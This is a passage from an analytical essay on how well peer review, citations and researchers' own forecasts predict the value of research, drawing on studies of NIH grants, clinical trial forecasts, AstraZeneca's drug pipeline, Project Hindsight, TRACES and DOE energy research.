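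Percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 28.9, so $k$ is about 2.8. With $r = 0.094$, $R$ is about 0.26, and the score would explain 7% of the variance instead of 1%. This is only an illustration, because a straight line that falls by 6 citations per point would predict negative citations for the weakest third of proposals, and nobody knows what the rejected projects would have produced.

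Differences in controls matter less for citations. Fang and colleagues could not adjust for the year of the award. They point out that papers now attract more citations than in 1980 and that NIH has become more selective, which could produce a correlation between good scores and high citations even if scores did not predict citations among grants awarded in the same year. But when Li and Agha compared only grants from the same committee and year, the link with citations did not weaken, although the link with publications fell from 14.6% to 8.8%.

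Peer review scores probably carry a real but weak signal near the funding cut-off, where the decisions are hardest. Fang and colleagues conclude that scores are informative only at the very top, and *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 paper, repeats that there is "essentially no signal" between the 2nd and 20th percentiles. This is probably too strong. Fang and colleagues found no significant difference between neighbouring percentiles in that range, but each percentile has only about 5,000 grants, and citations vary so much that the difference between two neighbours has a standard error of about 12 citations, more than the 9.6 that a steady decline would produce. Li and Agha's smoothed curves show citations falling through to the 50th percentile.

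### Whether another panel would agree

The scores may predict later output so poorly partly because a different panel would have scored the same applications differently. NIH's review meetings are confidential, so Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) held their own for *‘Your comments are meaner than your score’*. They divided 42 experienced reviewers into four panels, which scored applications from a shared pool of 25 cancer research proposals. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

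| Agreement | Assigned reviewers before discussion | Assigned reviewers after discussion | Whole panel after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

Discussion increased agreement within each panel but widened the differences between panels. On a scale where 10 is best and 90 is worst, one application received 20, 29 and 50 from three panels, and the fourth panel ranked it too low to discuss. Videos of the meetings show how discussion can have this effect. In one case, all three assigned reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair remarked that the concerns they had raised were serious for such a good score. One reviewer changed to a 5, and the other two immediately followed. Near-unanimous scores from a panel are therefore weaker evidence than similar scores from the same number of reviewers working separately.

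The panel-level comparison uses only the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed. These were among the stronger applications, so range restriction lowers the agreement here too. The experiment shows that panels disagree about good proposals, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can recognise bad ones.

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) used a larger sample of 412 reviewers, who gave each of 48 NIH proposals about 26 reviews. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.2 and that it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the applicant, possibly because publications and past grants are easy to count. The reviewers did not discuss the proposals, and this sample was also narrow because NIH had eventually funded all 48 projects.

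Reviewers appear to agree more when weak applications are included. In *Why do reviewers disagree*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65, still below the 0.75 conventionally considered good. Only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable tendencies of individual reviewers, so correcting unusual reviewers would not help much. Reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members.

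*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* similarly reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones.

In 2024 the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, had the same 140 proposals judged by its usual panel and, separately, by the applicants, who reviewed each other's proposals. Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues (2026) report in *Applicants as reviewers* that the panel chose 11 proposals and the applicants chose 10, with three in common. Two random selections would have had 0.8 proposals in common on average, so the two processes shared some standard of quality, but most of the winners were chosen by only one process.

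### How noisy the yardstick is

Citations are noisy, which limits how well any reviewer could appear to perform. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki compared experts' scores for biomedical papers with the papers' citations about six years after publication and found a correlation of 0.38. It fell to 0.15 when they controlled for the journal's standing.

If citations, like reviewers' scores, are merit plus independent error, the expected correlation between the two is

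$$r = \frac{V_m}{\sqrt{(V_m + V_s)(V_m + V_c)}},$$

where $V_m$ is again the variance in merit, and $V_s$ and $V_c$ are the error variances of scores and citations. With $V_c$ at 1.5 times $V_m$, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki's lower estimate, even a perfect judge of merit ($V_s = 0$) would have a correlation of only 0.63 with citations. Their higher estimate, which attributes the whole effect of the journal to bias, puts $V_c$ at 5.6 times $V_m$ and lowers the perfect judge's correlation to 0.39. A weak correlation with citations is therefore compatible with fairly good judgement.

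Experts are far from perfect judges, though. In a second set of papers, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki looked at those with 90 to 110 citations. Experts called papers from the highest-ranked journals "exceptional" about ten times as often as papers from low-ranked journals.

### Whether citations can validate peer review

Lindner and Nakamura argue that studies like these cannot test NIH's reviewers. Both worked for the NIH office that manages most of the reviews, so they had an interest in the answer, but several of their objections are sound.

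About 15% of the funded applications in their data would have been rejected if NIH had followed the scores strictly. Staff chose them over better-scoring applications, and often negotiated changes to the budget or design before funding them. A project that NIH funded despite a poor score is therefore likely to be better than its score suggests. This fits Li and Agha's data, in which worse scores went with more citations among the 1% of grants with percentiles above 50.

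Lindner and Nakamura also object to using citations as a measure. Scientists often cite whatever supports their own argument, and they cite striking positive results more than equally relevant null results. Some papers with over 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong.

Selective funding and renegotiation make reviewers look worse than they are, but the correlation with citations overstates how well they judge grants if they and citing authors both prefer famous laboratories and surprising results. The patent results weaken this second concern a little, since private firms hold most of the patents and have less reason to share academic tastes.

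Lindner and Nakamura say a proper test would have to fund proposals at random across the whole range of scores, leave the projects unchanged, and measure whether the results were valid as well as influential. No such test existed when they wrote, so if they are right, the validity of NIH's reviews is unproven.

Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, found 48 studies testing whether peer review predicts research output. Of these, 69% used bibliometrics and only 25% used more than one measure of output. Peer review showed some predictive validity in 91% of the studies that included unfunded applicants and in 71% of the others. The 91% is hard to interpret because the funding itself probably helped successful applicants produce more. "Some validity" can also mean a very small effect. Gallo and Glisson's overall reading is that reviewers can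 separate poor proposals from good ones but have trouble separating the good from the excellent.

The results also depend heavily on the method of calculation. Studies at NIH's heart and lung institute found no link between scores and citations per dollar, but a reanalysis that did not divide by the budget found a moderate link between scores and citations. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) reports that scores explained 44% of the variance in citations for 227 biomedical projects at another funder, after projects with the same score were averaged together. This averaging removes most of the variation between individual projects. In the same data, 30% of the projects produced 89% of the citation impact.

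### The Italian comparison with early citations

A funder that judges research by citations could count early citations instead of using reviewers. Abramo, D'Angelo and Reale (2019), in *Peer review vs bibliometrics*, tested this on 7,276 papers that Italian institutions had submitted to a national assessment of research from 2001 to 2003. Reviewers had put each paper into one of four classes, from "limited" to "excellent". Abramo and colleagues sorted the papers into the same classes twice, first by early citations combined with the journal's standing, and then by citations up to January 2018.

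In the table below, weighted kappa measures agreement between two sets of classes, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The last two columns are calculated from Abramo and colleagues' published counts.

| Early judgement | Weighted kappa with the 2018 classes | Share of "excellent" papers that were in the top class in 2018 | Likelihood ratio of an "excellent" rating |
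|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 0.17 | 62% | 1.9 |
| Citations after one year | 0.35 | 67% | 2.4 |
| Citations after three years | 0.55 | 76% | 3.7 |

Abramo and colleagues conclude that early citations are the better predictor, even after one year. This is partly circular because the 2018 totals include the early citations, and anything that attracts citations without adding merit, such as a famous journal, raises both counts. Abramo and colleagues also used the weights for citations and journal standing that best predicted later citations, whereas the reviewers were grading quality against international standards. Citations are the study's only outcome, so we can't tell from it which method better measures merit.

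Part of the gap in kappa also comes from how the reviewers used the scale. They rated 2,411 papers excellent, while 3,366 ended up in the top class, and this mismatch lowers kappa even if the reviewers ranked the papers well. The advantage of one-year citations is much smaller in the likelihood ratios, which cover only the "excellent" rating.

Abramo and colleagues credit reviewers with one strength: they put only 41 of the eventual top-class papers in the lowest class, while one-year citations put 182 there. This was because reviewers rarely gave the lowest grade, not because they were better at spotting late successes. They gave it to only 174 papers, of which 24% ended up in the top class, compared with 18% of the 1,004 papers that one-year citations put in the lowest class.

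In an Irish study from October 2026, *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, Sajindra and Ó Colgáin ranked researchers by how many papers they had in the most-cited tenth of their fields. Researchers with more than one such paper in a year tended to have more in later years. In the groups of peer-reviewed award winners they examined, the median winner had either no such paper or fewer than the median researcher in the ranking. But this is a demanding comparison, because the ranking only includes people with at least one highly cited paper. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin also say that they do not equate citations with quality.

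### Changes at NIH and the missing reassessments

NIH is moving away from fine distinctions between scores. In November 2025, to clear a backlog, it cut the share of applications that committees discuss from about 50% to 33% (NIH, *My Application Was Scored as “Competitive But Not Discussed” During Review*, 2026). That month it also told its institutes to weigh reviews alongside agency priorities and budgets instead of relying on numerical cut-offs (Cobb, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*, 2026).

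NIH's *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) goes further. Committees would still score applications, but applicants and NIH programme staff would see only one of three labels: "Most Competitive" for the top 25%, "Competitive" for the next 25%, and "Not Discussed". This fits the evidence that small differences in score mean little. However, it would also hide the difference between the 1st percentile and the 20th, and Li and Agha found that scores were most strongly related to later output among the best-scoring applications. Staff would have to choose within the top quarter using the written reviews and their own judgement, and there is very little evidence on how well they do this.

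Funders could learn more by asking independent experts to judge projects after they finish. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin observe that such reassessment of individual projects is "largely absent from contemporary research funding systems". The experts would still make reviewers' usual errors, but their judgments would not depend on citations, and they could see what the project found. The Volkswagen Foundation has a good opportunity to try this because it committed to funding both its panel's choices and its applicants' choices. But only eight projects were chosen by the panel alone and seven by the applicants alone, so the comparison could reveal only a very large difference.

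## Investigators' forecasts for their own clinical trials

Clinical trials leave less room for dispute about whether they succeeded than papers or grants, which people can argue about for years. Before recruiting patients, investigators register the trial in a public database and state what they will measure, how many patients they want and when they expect to finish. Anyone can ask them at the start how likely they are to meet each of these goals, then check the answers later without relying on reviewers or citations.

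A "positive" result means only that the new treatment did significantly better than the alternative, so the forecasts measure investigators' ability to predict results, not to judge the quality of their work.

### What 740 investigators predicted

For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 trials registered between 2013 and 2017. Of these investigators, 740 (16.7%) replied. Each gave the probability that one of their trials would have a positive result, recruit its full number of patients and finish by the registered date. Some of the outcomes were known by June 2019.

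| | Positive result | Full recruitment | Finished on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known outcome | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| How often it happened | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Brier score of the forecasts | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Discrimination (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

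On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Forecasting 80% therefore scores better on average than forecasting 50% only if the event happens more than 65% of the time. The most common forecast for finishing on time was 80%, and 13% of the trials finished on time.

The base rates come from other trials. For example, of 7,327 trials that were registered in the same period and ended by late 2019, 27.3% finished on time. An investigator who had given this rate as their forecast would have scored 0.14 instead of 0.52.

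The last row of the table gives the chance that a trial in which the event happened had a higher forecast than one in which it didn't. Investigators did fairly well on this measure for positive results, although with only 104 trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85. Each investigator forecast a single trial, so the measure compares different people's forecasts. That kind of comparison was nearly useless for machine-learning authors.

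As with the invented group at the start, a reader could try to correct for the inflation by lowering every forecast by the average error. This reduces the Brier score by the square of that error, to roughly 0.22 for positive results, 0.25 for recruitment and 0.17 for finishing on time. Forecasting the observed rate for every trial would score 0.25, 0.24 and 0.12. The corrected forecasts therefore clearly improve on the observed rate only for positive results.

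Investigators' doubts were more informative than their confidence, and a uniform correction to their forecasts doesn't account for this. The published percentages imply that 34 of the 61 trials with a forecast above 50% had a positive result (56%), compared with 11 of the other 43 (26%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.7 for a forecast above 50% and about 0.45 for a forecast of 50% or less. About one in six of the investigators who gave themselves a 50% chance or less of reaching their recruitment target reached it, compared with 48% of the rest. Doubts about finishing on time had almost no predictive value, because nearly everyone finished late.

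Some investigators were overconfident by any standard. Investigators usually plan a trial to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting the effect they hope for, if that effect is real. Someone whose trial has an 80% chance of detecting it should rarely forecast more than 80%, yet 22% of investigators forecast 90% or more.

The forecasts probably reflect more than what investigators believed. Investigators had no reward for accuracy, and 98% of their forecasts for positive results were multiples of five or simple fractions like a third. Some may have wanted to sound confident, and others may have said 50% because they thought an investigator ought to be uncertain. The scoring was also strict, since a trial that recruited 99 of 100 patients or closed a day late counted as a failure. On the other hand, Benjamin and colleagues suspect that trials with positive results report sooner. If so, the 104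 trials make investigators look more realistic than they are.

Investigators have long been over-optimistic about recruitment. *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* cites Muench's third law, a humorous rule to divide the number of patients promised by at least ten. The paper attributes this over-optimism partly to planners who extrapolate from their best past experiences.

### Hoped-for treatment effects

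Trial plans contain another kind of forecast, because investigators have to state the size of the effect they hope to find. This size determines how many patients they need, and detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many. In cancer research, investigators usually state the effect as a hazard ratio, which compares how fast deaths or relapses occur in the two groups. A hazard ratio of 0.70 means the rate is 30% lower with the new treatment.

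Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2011), in *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results*, examined 359 phase III trials run under the US National Cancer Institute. Phase III trials are the large trials meant to settle whether a treatment works. Only 17% of the 359 found effects that matched their investigators' expectations. The median ratio between expected and observed hazard ratios, which would be 1 if the investigators were right, was 1.34 in trials with conclusive results and 1.86 in the rest.

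Zakeri, Noticewala and colleagues (2018), in *‘Optimism bias’ in contemporary national clinical trial network phase III trials*, repeated the exercise for 130 trials published between 2007 and 2017. The median discrepancy was 1.07 in trials with a statistically significant effect and 1.32 in the others. At these medians, investigators who hoped to cut the death rate by 30% would have observed cuts of 25% and 8% respectively.

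Zakeri and colleagues conclude that optimism has declined, based on a weak comparison with the older trials studied by Djulbegovic and colleagues. Zakeri and colleagues split trials by statistical significance, whereas Djulbegovic and colleagues split them by whether the result was conclusive, and a trial can conclusively show that a treatment doesn't help. About 70% of the older trials were conclusive, while only 21.5% of the newer ones found a significant benefit. The share of trials that achieved the hoped-for effect actually fell, from 17% to 9.8%.

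Djulbegovic and colleagues also argue that optimism contributes to inconclusive results. This is plausible, since a trial planned around too large an effect will recruit too few patients. But the gap between 1.34 and 1.86 is weak evidence for it. A trial that finds a small effect by chance is more likely to be inconclusive and also makes its investigators look more over-optimistic, even if they planned it no differently from anyone else.

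The hoped-for effects may not be sincere predictions, so a funder may be wrong to read them as what the team expects. Benjamin and colleagues point out that investigators who know they can't recruit many patients may choose an effect large enough for a small trial to detect. In the newer cancer trials, 64.6% of the plans included no reason for the assumed effect.

Investigators also underrate existing treatments. *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcome in randomised trials* reports preliminary results showing that the control group did better than the planners had expected in 33 of 45 childhood cancer trials. A new treatment can then perform about as well as the investigators hoped and still show little advantage over the existing one.

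External review seems to correct little of this optimism. Jansen, Groenwold and Dekkers (2025), in *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism*, followed 50 trials that a Dutch ethics committee approved between 2015 and 2018. In 40, the hoped-for effect was larger than the observed one. The committee commented on nine of the sample size calculations, mostly to point out errors or missing details, and asked only three teams to justify their assumptions. Its review reduced the overestimate in just one trial, by correcting an arithmetic mistake. Overestimates were small in trials that had used pilot data and large in those that relied on expert opinion, though each group contained few trials and the groups differed in other ways. This fits Benjamin and colleagues' advice that reviewers ask confident investigators for supporting evidence, such as a feasibility study.

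### Whether outsiders forecast better

Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2021), in *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, asked each of 137 cancer specialists to forecast five ongoing trials in their own specialty. On average they gave a trial a 34% chance of a positive result, and 40% of the trials were positive, so as a group they were not over-optimistic. But they were barely better than chance at telling which trials would succeed, with a discrimination of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always forecasting 50%. Pooling the forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25 but did not improve discrimination.

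Outside experts forecast more accurately in a later experiment. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (2023), Doussau, Kane and colleagues collected 1,217 forecasts from 148 experts about 25 cancer trials. The experts had Brier scores of 0.21 to 0.22 and discrimination of 0.70 to 0.73. Half of them had first practised on five completed trials and learned how accurate they had been, but this training did not significantly improve their forecasts.

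These experts discriminated about as well as the lead investigators in the 2022 survey (0.76) and were better calibrated. Lowering the investigators' forecasts by their average error gives the two groups nearly the same Brier score. This is what one would expect if insiders and outsiders had similar information but insiders inflated their forecasts. However, the two studies used different trials, and some sets of trials are easier to predict than others.

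A fair comparison between investigators and other experts needs both groups to forecast the same trials. In *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020) compared forecasts of three trials by 71 neurology experts, some of whom were investigators in the trials. The investigators were about as accurate as the other experts and no more optimistic. Both groups forecast poorly. Experts gave ranges that they were 95% sure would contain the result, but only 44% of the experts gave ranges that did. With only three trials, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the groups.

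Clinical trial results are hard to forecast partly because doctors consider it unethical to assign patients to treatments at random if they already know which one is better. Comparisons with predictable results should therefore never reach a large trial. *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* cites several analyses in which new cancer treatments turned out better than existing ones about as often as they turned out worse. Forecasters face a form of range restriction, because the easy cases have already been removed.

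Insiders and outsiders agree more when they judge results than when they predict them. In many cancer trials, the patients' own doctors check scans to see whether tumours have shrunk, and outside readers who don't know the treatment then assess the same scans. Dello Russo and Navarra (2022), in *Local Investigators Significantly Overestimate Overall Response Rates*, reviewed trials without a control group and found that the doctors reported higher response rates than the outside readers did. But *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs*, which covers trials where everyone knows who received which treatment, found that doctors did not overestimate response rates and only slightly overestimated the treatment's effect on how soon the disease progressed.

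### Defences of optimism

Over-optimism can harm patients. A trial that recruits too few of them exposes people to the risks of a new treatment without learning whether it works. Benjamin and Kimmelman, in *The Research Optimist's Defense*, consider five reasons why unrealistic optimism might nevertheless be acceptable. They find some force in each, but none that removes the moral concern. The evidence from trials affects the five quite differently:

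- Optimism can't be assessed objectively. This is true of any single trial, because a sensible forecast of 90% will sometimes fail. It is hard to maintain about 536 trials with an average forecast of 72% and a success rate of 13%.
- Researchers aren't used to probabilities, so their forecasts are hard to interpret. This is a good objection to the survey. But registered completion dates and hoped-for treatment effects don't require anyone to state a probability, and they are too optimistic as well.
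- Optimism is good for research. Perhaps few people would spend five years on a trial they expected to fail. The surveys can't test this, because they measure only accuracy.
- Oversight cancels out the effects. The Dutch ethics committee mostly didn't do so, although it is only one committee, and funders and regulators also review trials.
- Nothing can be done. A short training exercise did fail to improve experts' forecasts. But a funder can look up the base rate without changing what any investigator believes.

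None of the five works as a general excuse. The claim that optimism is useful holds up best, mainly because there is so little evidence for or against it. Investigators could also accept that claim without giving funders inflated forecasts, since a person can be determined to try something and still admit that it will probably fail.

### Stopping drug projects at AstraZeneca

Drug companies lose their own money when they are too optimistic about a drug. Pharmaceutical Executive's *Knowing When to Pull the Plug On Your Experimental Drug* (2004) estimated that a drug in clinical trials costs about $30,000 a day. It quoted Gary Cupit, a vice-president at Novartis, as saying "we always cling to products a year longer than we should". At that rate, the extra year costs about $11 million per drug.

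AstraZeneca tried to deal with this in 2005, when it put John Patterson in charge of drug development. In Pharmaceutical Executive's *A crush of Phase III failures triggered an R&D turnaround at AstraZeneca*, Patterson described making each late-stage team write down why its drug would be valuable and what could go wrong. He then reviewed the company's other 70 or 80 molecules and concluded that it should be "much more brutal" about quality. At the same time, the company was putting more drugs into development. It had started nine or ten small molecules in 2001, and by the time of the interview it expected to start about 24 a year.

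AstraZeneca later examined 142 of its projects from 2005 to 2010, of which 94 had closed. Krol (2014) reports in *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* that an unusually large share of the company's drugs passed phase I, which mainly tests safety in small groups, but unusually many then failed in phase II, which looks for signs that the drug works. The company had judged teams by how many compounds they had in testing, so teams added "back-up" molecules that barely differed from the main drug. One project had seven back-ups that all failed because of the same toxic effect.

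Many teams later said they had doubted the biology. Among projects that closed because the drug didn't work, 40% of the teams said they had lacked either clear evidence linking the drug's target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. More than 40% of teams reported low confidence in their target even in the later part of phase II. If these answers are accurate, the teams had useful information, but the company's goals gave them a reason to carry on regardless. The answers may not be entirely accurate, because people can easily remember having had doubts about a project once they know it failed. Kouros-Mehr (2014), in *Retrospective analysis of a pharmaceutical company's R&D pipeline*, describes how the review used questionnaires sent to members of the project teams, many of whom already knew that their project had failed.

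Answers about specific evidence are harder to distort in this way. Among phase II trials where the team reported a known genetic link between the target and the human disease, only 27% had failed. A funder may learn more by asking a team what evidence it has than by asking how confident it feels. But more than half of the closed projects were closed over safety, and good evidence about the target would not have saved them.

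After 2011, AstraZeneca ran fewer early projects and required teams to explain why their drug should affect the disease. In pharmaphorum's *AstraZeneca now led by science, not commercial milestones, says R&D head*, Mene Pangalos, who had joined as a research head in 2010, described the change as a move from "milestone seeking" to "truth seeking". The share of drug candidates that got through phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

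It's unclear how much of this improvement came from better decisions about which projects to stop. *Six decades of evidence*, which discusses why drugs fail in trials, notes that AstraZeneca also changed how it chose targets, selected patients and tested safety. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) objects that the figures cover well-established targets and familiar types of drug, and a company can raise its success rate by attempting easier things. The figures are also AstraZeneca's assessment of itself. Between 2005 and 2010, the company had a central review but still rewarded teams for the number of drugs they advanced, which suggests that a central review achieves little while those rewards remain.

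Stopping more projects can also mean abandoning drugs that work. AstraZeneca had written off olaparib, a cancer drug, and revived it only because its scientists insisted. They had found that it could help patients with BRCA-mutated ovarian cancer. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved the drug in December 2014.

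## Project Hindsight, TRACES and the review of US energy research

AstraZeneca's review covered projects that had closed only a few years earlier. In the 1960s, two US government agencies looked back over decades to find out which research had led to useful technology, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions. The Department of Defense's Project Hindsight gave almost no credit to research done purely for the sake of knowledge. TRACES, a study for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds mostly academic research, credited such research with most of the important steps.

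### Tracing weapons back to research

By the mid-1960s, the Department of Defense was spending well over $1 billion a year on research and early development, and it wanted to know what it had gained from the money. After a year of pilot studies, it set up a study in July 1965 that collected data until mid-1967. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969) is the final report of that study. Teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 military systems, including nuclear missiles, torpedoes, a transport aircraft and a howitzer. Each team looked for technology that an older system with the same job had lacked. It asked the designers where each idea had come from, then questioned the people they named, until it reached the originator.

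The teams counted "events", short periods of work in which someone had a new idea and first showed that it was feasible. They documented 710, probably between a third and a half of those they could have found with more time. They classed an event as science if it concerned mathematics, theory or natural phenomena, and as technology if it produced, for example, a new material or the first device able to perform some basic function.

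Of the events, 91% were technology and 9% were science. Even in the science events, 98% of the researchers seemed to have been working mainly on a practical problem. Research done mainly to extend knowledge therefore accounted for well under 1% of all events.

The tracing also showed that some insiders had been over-optimistic. The department had begun developing at least three of the systems after receiving assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed. One was the Lance missile, and about 41% of its events occurred after development began. The report attributes this to design engineers extrapolating from experience, which works less well the more advanced the new system is.

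Other experts in the field were not reliable judges either. The teams closely examined a sample of important scientific contributions and found that the researchers' peers had known about the work but disagreed strongly about its merit. Each researcher broke with the group and found money elsewhere. However, the teams traced only research that ended up in weapons, so they could not count researchers who defied their colleagues and turned out to be wrong.

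### The National Science Foundation's reply

Hindsight's conclusions about science caused a dispute before the first results came out in 1966. Officials at the NSF and the White House's Office of Science and Technology objected to a draft that called the contribution of recent undirected science very small. The department rewrote the passage to say that recent science had contributed most when it was oriented towards a need.

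The NSF commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traces five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen gas). It follows ferrites from crystal chemistry in 1895, through telecommunications and the theory of magnetism, to their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

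About 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, which meant a search for knowledge without special regard for its use. Another 20% were mission-oriented research and 10% were development and application. Non-mission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
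| What the researchers traced | 20 military systems, mostly improvements on older ones | Five new civilian innovations |
| Earliest research they counted | Usually 1945, or 1935 for science | 1850s |
| Where they stopped | After development of the system had begun | When the innovation first appeared |
| Share of events with no practical aim | Well under 1% | About 70% |

### Why the two studies disagree

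The starting dates explain part of the gap. The department began developing the Hound Dog missile in 1956, so a search back to 1945 covered only 11 years. Hindsight's data suggest that this was too short to capture the contribution of undirected science. Basic research directed at a problem was typically used in a weapon about nine years after its conception, but some undirected research took 20 years or more.

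The published TRACES figures allow a rough estimate of how much it matters how far back a study looks. By 20 years before the innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. By 10 years before, the figures were 85% and 62%. If all the development events came in the last 10 years, looking back only 20 years would have reduced the non-mission share of all events from 70% to about 48%, and looking back only 10 years would have reduced it to about 37%. Both shares are still far above Hindsight's.

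The definitions probably matter at least as much. TRACES classified research as mission-oriented only if it served a specific application, whereas Hindsight classified research as directed if it related to any identifiable practical problem. If a physicist studied magnetic materials because telephone companies needed better ones, but had no particular product in mind, the work could be "non-mission" in TRACES and "directed" in Hindsight.

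Many of Hindsight's events could change category in this way. According to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 61% of them met the needs of a specific weapon system, 27% met the general needs of a broad class of weapons, and 9% were scientific research. Under the strictest reading of the TRACES definition, the last two groups, 36% of the events, would be non-mission. This is an upper limit, because much of the 27% was engineering that would probably have counted as development in TRACES. Still, dates and definitions together could account for most of the difference between the studies. The TRACES researchers also had a lot of discretion, because a separate team classified the events for each innovation without a detailed common rubric.

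The choice of innovations also affected the results. A new torpedo shares most of its science with the old torpedo, and Hindsight deliberately left out whatever the two had in common. A product with no predecessor, such as the contraceptive pill, depends more on new science. The Hindsight report concedes that the pattern it found would not hold for the first atomic bomb, which depended on a few very important contributions from Einstein, Fermi and other physicists.

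Hindsight also gave every event the same weight, so the transistor counted for no more than a better way of welding aluminium. The report defends this on the grounds that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components were still large, heavy and unreliable. This shows that the computer needed all its parts, but not that they were equally hard to replace. If one engineer hadn't found a better way to weld aluminium, another might have done so within months. The count also depends on how finely the researchers divide the work, since one discovery can be recorded as a single event or a chain of six.

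Both agencies got answers that suited them. The Department of Defense had directly paid for 85% of Hindsight's events and its contractors for another 9%, although the department had supplied only about $10 billion of the $16 billion that the country spent on such research between 1945 and 1963. It concluded that nobody else would meet its needs and that it should keep asking for money. But its teams had started from weapons and questioned weapons designers, which made this result likely. Hindsight was also largely a self-assessment, because the teams were mostly the department's own staff. The department used them partly because companies might have withheld information from an outside contractor.

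TRACES was not fully independent either. NSF staff worked closely with the contractor, and one aim was to support the theory that innovation rests on a broad base of earlier knowledge. In both studies, the choices researchers made before they started counting had such a large effect that nobody needed to falsify anything.

The Department of Defense warned against using Hindsight to judge basic science. The report's preface says that the study did not examine the role of basic science. The main text adds that people who knew nothing of wave mechanics could hardly have invented the transistor. Engineers constantly used the laws of Newton and Maxwell, which they had learned as students, but the study did not count this. The report describes such education as an important payoff of undirected research.

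Neither study established what would have happened without the agency's funding. A funder needs an estimate of this, called a counterfactual, to know what its money changed. Crystal chemistry, for example, was necessary for ferrites, but scientists would probably have developed it without any particular funder. Hindsight was also supposed to produce an index comparing the value of research with its cost, but the researchers never managed to construct one. They found that most results had several uses and that a weapon's improvement came from many advances combined, so they had no good way to divide the credit.

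### Was energy research worth it?

In 2001 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, made a more serious attempt to estimate what would have happened without the research it was reviewing. Congress had asked for an assessment of the Department of Energy's research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels since 1978. The committee's report, *Energy Research at DOE: Was It Worth It?*, is based on 39 case studies, including expensive failures, whereas Hindsight had covered only research that someone used.

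The committee used the same framework for every case. It classified benefits as economic, environmental or security benefits, and then by how certain they were. "Realised" benefits came from technology already in use. "Options" were technologies that worked but would be worth using only if prices or policies changed. "Knowledge" covered scientific and technical learning that had not yet led to either. These categories kept the department from adding possible future benefits to money that consumers had already saved.

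The committee generally assumed that industry would have introduced the same technology five years later without the department's help, so it credited the department with only about five years of savings. It also measured savings against the next best alternative and counted only equipment installed by 2005.

The department's staff supplied much of the information for the case studies, but the outside committee judged the benefits by its own rules. This seems a sensible division of labour, because the staff knew the projects best but did not decide what counted as a benefit. The committee found that the department had no consistent method for estimating benefits and recommended that it adopt a framework like the committee's.

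| Programmes | Approximate cost (1999 dollars) | Approximate realised economic benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy efficiency, 1978–2000 | $7 billion | $30 billion |
| Fossil energy, 1978–1986 | $6 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Fossil energy, 1986–2000 | $4.5 billion | $7.4 billion |

The fossil energy figures also show how much a reviewer's verdict depends on the period chosen. The programme roughly broke even over the full 22 years. It lost money in the early years, when the government was paying for large projects to make synthetic fuels from coal, and did well afterwards.

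Nearly all of the $30 billion from energy efficiency came from three small projects, on refrigerator compressors, electronic ballasts for fluorescent lights, and window glass that retains heat. Together they cost the department roughly $12 million, less than 0.2% of the $7 billion. Most of the other projects could have failed without changing the overall verdict. When returns are this concentrated, the share of projects that succeed is a poor measure of a programme. The invented research group could have "eight successes out of ten" and still miss the only valuable result, while a group with one success in ten could be an excellent investment.

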